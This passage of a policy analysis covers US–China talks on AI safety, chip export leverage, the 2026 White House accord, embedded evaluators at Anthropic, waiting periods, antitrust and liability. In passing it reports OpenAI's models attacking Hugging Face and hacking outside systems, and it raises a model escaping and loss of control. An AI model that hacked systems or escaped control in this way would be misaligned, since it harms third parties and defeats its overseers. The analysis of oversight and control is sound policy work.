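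China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps in a one-page statement. It also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing and managing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

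A week later, Trump seemed to pull back. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down such calls when he announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

#### November: Shenzhen

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in other countries' data centres. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

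Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same split as in September, with Xi again calling for human control.

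Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not take major military action by itself. This goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

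#### December: Miami

The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up most of the meeting, because a tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. The summit itself is unlikely to produce much on AI. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had already stripped down the G20's agenda.

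#### What the two governments have agreed

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments announced it | What it will try to achieve |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Memorandum on military crises | China says both agreed to sign it | How far it will cover AI |
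| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | What counts as "major", and how anyone would check |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says the leaders agreed to develop them | Everything, including what "minimum" means |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | The United States raised it as a subject for talks | Whether China will commit to anything |
| American chip controls | In dispute | Whether either side will bargain over them |

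None of this limits how capable an AI system can be. The military understanding restricts how governments use AI, so either country could train a far more capable model without breaking it. The incident channel might help after a model escaped, but only if the other government answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

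Still, the leaders of the two governments were talking about joint rules by November, though in January the governments had no regular way of discussing AI. Trump's public statements have been so inconsistent that the working-level meetings are probably a better guide to what his government will accept.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

The United States could use its control over advanced chips to press China into an agreement. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to offer to drop the threat if both countries accept a binding pace of development. In the payoff example, a penalty of more than 3 points would make racing worse than cooperating when the rival cooperates, even for a government that saw no danger. A government that put the risk at 20 per cent would need a penalty of only 1.2 points, because it already expects less from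 racing.

A penalty works as pressure only if China can avoid it by cooperating, but American policy has not worked that way. Trump won a trade truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering any chips. About six weeks later, he decided to let China buy some anyway, apparently for nothing in return (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Then in November 2026, his government tightened controls on chip sales just before a summit, without publicly offering to relax them if China accepted a limit. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American chip policy does not depend on what they do about AI safety.

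This leverage may also be shrinking. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the American controls, and that its government has signalled that customers will have to keep using Huawei's chips, with foreign ones filling the gaps. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy with a licence, though he thought its own industry was probably many years behind. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* had earlier cited reports of orders for more than two million. If Chinese companies want the chips but their government discourages them from buying, offering more H200s will not persuade that government to sign a treaty.

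The AI Frontiers article proposes matching the quality of exported chips to the best that China can make, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. That might be sensible trade policy, but as part of a treaty it would run into Salib and Goldstein's objection, because a fixed American advantage would keep China permanently in second place.

A better bargain might be for the United States to sell China more chips on condition that they go to declared data centres that inspectors can visit. China would get something it has asked for, and inspectors could monitor the chips from the start. The United States would have to accept the same inspections at home. It would also risk China expelling the inspectors and keeping the chips.

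China also has leverage through its rare-earth exports, which the United States is still trying to get back to normal. Economic pressure on China could therefore start a trade war that would make talks on AI harder.

### Sharing the benefits

Governments could also reward countries for joining an agreement on limits. In the example, a reward worth more than 3 points would have the same effect as a penalty of that size, and it would cause less resentment. For countries without frontier developers, the reward could be cheap access to approved models, help with using them in medicine or farming, and a say in how the agreement works.

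The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how rewards and pressure can work together. Twenty-four countries signed it in 1987. Members agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still held back, joining in 1991 and 1992 after richer members had set up a fund to help pay for the change. Every country is now a member.

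However, chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and no army needed those gases to stay ahead of its enemies. A model that can do the work of a superintelligence has no safe substitute. A treaty could at best offer existing AI and narrower tools, which might satisfy a country that wants better hospitals but not one that wants military superiority.

Sharing AI can also spread its dangers. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Countries that share AI could reduce this risk by selling access to models that run in monitored data centres instead of handing over the chips or the weights. But the supplier could then cut off its customers, so buyers would want a promise that did not depend on one government's goodwill. Customers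 were cut off this way in June, when an American licensing order led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone.

Promises to share the gains from future superintelligence are hard to believe. A country that controlled such a system might no longer need anyone's cooperation, and nobody could force it to keep its promise. Benefits that arrive every year while a limit on AI capabilities is in force are a more convincing reason to join.

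### Starting with a few countries

An agreement among all 193 members of the United Nations would take years, and most of them could not build a frontier model. The United States and China could start with an agreement between themselves, which would cover nearly all frontier development. Each would give something up in return for the other's restraint. Other governments might resent this, but few could quickly overtake the two countries, particularly if they and their chip suppliers restricted chip sales.

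American allies could form a coalition without China instead. Its members would trust one another more and would control most of the equipment needed to make advanced chips. They could agree on common tests and practise inspections on each other's data centres. But they could not bind China, the country they were most worried about, and limiting their own models would give it time to catch up. China would probably see the coalition as an attempt to contain it and put more effort into its own organisation of 29 countries.

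An alliance is a reasonable place to work out how an agreement would operate, but a poor place to first impose a ceiling on AI capabilities. Its members could, however, adopt a ceiling that took effect only once China accepted the same one. This would show China what it was being offered, and the members would lose little if China refused.

### Starting with narrow agreements

At the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei again suggested starting with the easiest agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed starting the September dialogue similarly, with a shared way of defining urgent safety concerns and some joint research.

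Narrow agreements let officials get to know one another and find out whether the other side keeps its promises. They also have good precedents. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and two months later they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The first limits on their long-range missiles followed in 1972.

But the test ban also shows the risk of a narrow agreement. It reduced radioactive fallout, which the public feared most, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A ban on AI-designed pathogens could likewise relieve public pressure while AI systems kept getting more capable.

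Nine years also passed between the hotline and the missile limits. That is too long to wait if superintelligence is only a few years away. The useful narrow agreements are therefore those that prepare for a limit on AI capabilities, such as a shared definition of a dangerous capability or a trial inspection of one data centre in each country. Another statement that humans should stay in control would be easier to get but would do little to prepare for a limit.

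Some critics think even talking is a mistake. Semafor found that sceptics of the proposed dialogue feared it could backfire, and that some supporters were also wary of trusting China. Opinion did not divide neatly by party. The Council on Foreign Relations article favours targeted talks combined with maximum pressure. The main danger seems to be that the United States might slow down because of promises it cannot check. It could exchange views or take part in a joint test of inspection methods without slowing down.

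### After a serious incident

Many people expect governments to act only after something goes badly wrong, and the events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. By late September, the heads of leading AI companies had publicly called for a slower pace, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, though they had not agreed to prevent such incidents by limiting the models.

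Governments responded to the Chernobyl disaster in much the same way. A Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days. Five months later, governments adopted one treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance, but neither restricted the building of reactors.

Even an enormous disaster may not bring rivals together. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States took no part. The American and Chinese governments spent much of that time arguing over where the virus came from. An AI disaster could be just as hard to trace. If a model shut down a country's power grid, the country's government might suspect a foreign attack and speed up its military AI work.

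Supporters of a limit can improve their chances by drafting an agreement, listing data centres and training some inspectors in advance. Negotiators could then make use of a few weeks of political attention after a serious incident. Relying on such an incident would still be reckless, because the first one serious enough to convince sceptical governments might also be impossible to stop.

### Public opinion

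Polls suggest that Americans would support a limit. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording deserves some caution, but a Gallup survey earlier that year had a similar result. Four in five respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

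Most of Gallup's respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a politician could truthfully claim public support for either slowing down or staying ahead. Pollsters learn more by asking whether people would accept a limit that let China catch up, or one that raised the price of the AI tools they use at work.

Support in a poll does not guarantee a treaty. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve one. In 1999, large majorities of Americans supported a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected a treaty to impose one by 51 votes to 48. Trump could avoid a Senate vote by making a less formal agreement with Xi, but a later president could abandon it just as easily, as Trump did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

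The popular campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s won wide support. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on one. Two years later, Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in 49 states. Most voters cared more about other things. But he also softened his language towards the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed, and the treaty also needed a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal.

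An agreement with China cannot rely on a similar movement there. The government restricts protest and holds no competitive national elections, and Chinese people seem less worried about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample probably overrepresented educated city-dwellers, but the gap is very large. Campaigners could make it easier for an American president to sign an agreement, but China's participation depends on convincing a small number of officials, who will want evidence that the danger is real and that the United States would be bound as tightly as China.

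## Getting developers to comply

A treaty binds governments, but private companies train most frontier models. Governments that accept a limit therefore have to make their own developers obey it. Several developers say they want to slow down, but they could lose a lot by doing so.

### What a limit costs a developer

The direct cost of waiting is fairly small. If a company left 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks when it could have rented each one out for $2 an hour, it would lose about $200 million. It would lose less if it used the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

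Losing a lead could cost a developer far more than the idle chips. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). If a delay led investors to value a $2 trillion company 5 per cent lower, its shareholders would lose $100 billion, 500 times the cost of the idle chips. Investors have reason to worry because many customers can easily switch to a better model. A company that loses customers has less money for its next model, and its researchers may leave for a rival with more chips.

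A company's leaders can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race, because a company that slows down alone takes all the losses while everyone shares any gain in safety. OpenAI has postponed its sale of shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Leaders may also believe the world is safer with their company ahead. Amodei argues in his November essay that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, caution can attract staff as well as lose them. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The argument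 is risky because it can justify almost any speed that keeps a careful company in the lead.

A developer that supports limits also has reason to lobby over the details. The company with the best model would gain from an immediate ban on training better ones, while a rival halfway through a larger training run would want the ban to start later. Similarly, Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that regulated cigarettes, and its rivals complained that the law's restrictions on advertising would protect the company's lead.

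### The calls to slow down in September

On 12 September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
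3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his view that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

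A company can agree that progress should be slower without committing to any particular pace. Still, there is some evidence of real restraint. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down some of their reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, to improve safety after models misbehaved.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that each company could set its own safe pace and that the threat of liability gave it a reason to. Huang said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a strict cap on compute.

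Their argument is reasonable for harms to a company's customers, who can sue or leave. It is weaker for loss of control. The victims might be strangers to the company, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's models attacked it, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed it, along with Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

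1. Internal controls would monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team would check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

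The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says governments might eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it, which probably explains why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The White House's proposed national framework for AI would not add an enforcer either, since it would override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

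A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers, and a company that sells shares must not mislead investors. But someone would have to prove the company broke its promise, which is easier with a promise to wait a fixed period than with a promise to have good controls.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner with ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

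A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms on which Anthropic gives independent researchers from METR employee-level access. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

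METR had less freedom in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It worked only from a report that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

#### What METR found

METR published its first high-access assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use.

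They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise them. If a law had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier pace, the assessment could not have shown whether Anthropic was complying.

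METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, especially for anyone who wants a slower race, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could read the redacted evidence too.

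#### Whether evaluators can be independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR.

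Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the AI company's employees working beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The comparison is not exact, because Andersen earned large fees from Enron, while METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of its models. However, evaluators who take no payment can still hope for a job at the company they assess.

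Amodei's preferred comparison is with the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Karpf replies that this works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Even that may not be enough, since a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could confirm or refute. Reliable tests for loss of control are also lacking. Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to checking whether a company waited 14 days than whether its model is safe.

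Evaluators can at least compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part. A law would have to require the companies with the most to hide to take part.

### Two weeks and six weeks

In November, Anthropic promised to observe a 14-day waiting period and to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer version of the waiting period, 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer.

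| | 14-day wait | Six-week delay | Proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it postpones | Using a new model to improve later ones | The main training run of one model | Using a new model to improve later ones |
| Who must obey | Anthropic | Anthropic | All frontier developers under the law |
| Who could change it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Legislators, or an agency that could lengthen it |
| What an evaluator would need | The date training ended and records of how staff and AI agents used the model | The original timetable and the chips' records | The same records as for the 14-day wait, from every developer |

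Ordinary customers couldn't check any of this. They can see when a company releases a model, but not when the model finished training or what the company's staff have done with it since. An embedded evaluator could check the records of the code, data and experiments behind the model's successor for signs that the model was used.

The six-week delay is harder to check, because chip records show when a training run started but not when it would otherwise have started. An evaluator would need a timetable written before Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic could also spend the six weeks on small experiments and then train the model with better methods, which would recover some of the lost time.

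Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short and objects to the idea that Anthropic should need promises from its competitors before waiting longer. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports a proposal called SURA (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness), which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei still believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

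Häggström is right that the delays are small. Even if Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace, stopping all work for 14 days would lose it only as much progress as it used to make in four weeks, and the rule does not stop all work.

The better argument for such short delays is that they test the rule. Anthropic will have to decide when a model has finished training and what counts as capability research, and its evaluators can see where staff get around the rule. Legislators could then copy what works. Other companies may also follow Anthropic's example, as OpenAI did within days when it promised to admit embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a small burden for a company, so competitors' willingness to adopt a waiting period would be a better test of Amodei's race to the top.

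Karpf does not think companies should set the pace. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic is still preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary promises, but it is less convincing against the legal waiting period, which an agency could lengthen and which would hold back the leading developer at least as much as its rivals.

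### When slowing down together is illegal

Any company can legally slow down on its own, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

Concern for safety does not automatically excuse agreements between competitors to limit competition. An association of American engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. There is also good reason to distrust companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969, the government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

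On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need to show that the companies actually agreed, since holding similar opinions is not enough. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules. But even a weak lawsuit could make executives more reluctant to talk to each other.

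Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. Both positions make sense, because they concern different activities. Two companies can usually warn each other about a dangerous flaw without breaking the law. They take a much bigger legal risk if each promises to delay its next model as long as the other does too.

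The White House accord does not remove that risk. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' approval does not make an illegal agreement between competitors lawful unless Congress has authorised it. The regular meetings the accord calls for could therefore give future plaintiffs more evidence.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered a question about a formal exemption from antitrust law opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which safety topics they may discuss with each other, and the Justice Department can tell a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Neither the guidance nor the department's answer would stop customers from suing or bind competition authorities in Europe.

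Congress could give supervised talks between developers stronger protection from antitrust law. In 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic without the usual antitrust risk. For a lasting limit, however, a law that each developer has to obey separately would be simpler, because the companies would not need to agree with one another about their pace.

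### Turning an international rule into national law

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalize the activities it bans under their own laws. Governments that joined an AI agreement could do the same and add several ways to catch violations early.

#### Licences and penalties

Trager and colleagues propose licences for large training runs and data centres. The licences could include the international limit and require the developer to keep records and admit evaluators. Regulators could then stop a forbidden run before it began, without having to prove it would cause harm. Cloud companies would have to refuse customers without a licence.

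Fines would have to be very large to deter developers. If a company expected to gain $20 billion by breaking a limit and had an even chance of being caught, only a fine of more than $40 billion would make the gamble unprofitable. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $100 billion would risk a fine of at most $3 billion. Losing its licence would hurt the developer more. Executives could also face prison for knowingly signing false statements, as American executives already do if they certify false company accounts.

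#### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible under its existing powers. Doing so could discourage careless releases without a new treaty.

Legal liability would do less to enforce a capability limit. If a company breaks the limit but causes no harm, nobody can sue it, and if it causes a catastrophe, it may be unable to pay the damages. Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of the risk in advance, though insurers would struggle to set a price.

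#### Audits

A regulator could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was examining. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the US Congress similarly created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, funded it through compulsory fees, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. An AI regulator could also move evaluators between companies every year or two and make them wait before taking a job with a developer.

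#### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Employees whose wealth is mostly in company shares can lose a lot of money by speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that could cost them their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. National law could void such agreements and let employees report directly to the regulator. It could also protect employees who report that a company has broken a waiting period, as well as those who report an immediate danger.

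### Moving abroad

A developer might move to a country outside the agreement to avoid strict rules. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, partly because the Bahamas had clearer rules for its business. A frontier developer would find moving harder, because it needs enormous data centres and thousands of staff. But it could send a small research team abroad and rent chips there.

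Governments could reduce the temptation by applying the limit to every company that sells AI in their markets, wherever it trains its models. They could also apply it to their own citizens abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do with its ban on chemical weapons. Together with restrictions on chip sales to non-members, these measures would probably deter any company that depended on American, European or Chinese customers. They would not deter a developer that a foreign government funded and supplied with chips.

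### When the industry shapes its own rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A captured regulator could set a limit too weak to restrain anybody, or one that restrains only newcomers. A large company can easily afford licences and audits that would ruin a small one, so the rules should apply only to developers near the frontier.

Expertise gives the industry much of its influence. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is safe to release, and suggests giving competitors a week or two to examine it. Competitors would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn the model's secrets. Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, and expects the industry would need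 to fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough compute. A government agency supervises the financial body and can reject its rules. Without similar supervision, an AI standards body would leave the companies in charge of their own limits.

Legislators can partly protect themselves by asking how much a proposed rule would burden the company that supports it. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows. Compulsory embedded evaluators fit that description, since they would mostly burden Anthropic's competitors. But a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would burden Anthropic too, because it would have to wait at least four times as long as it has chosen to.
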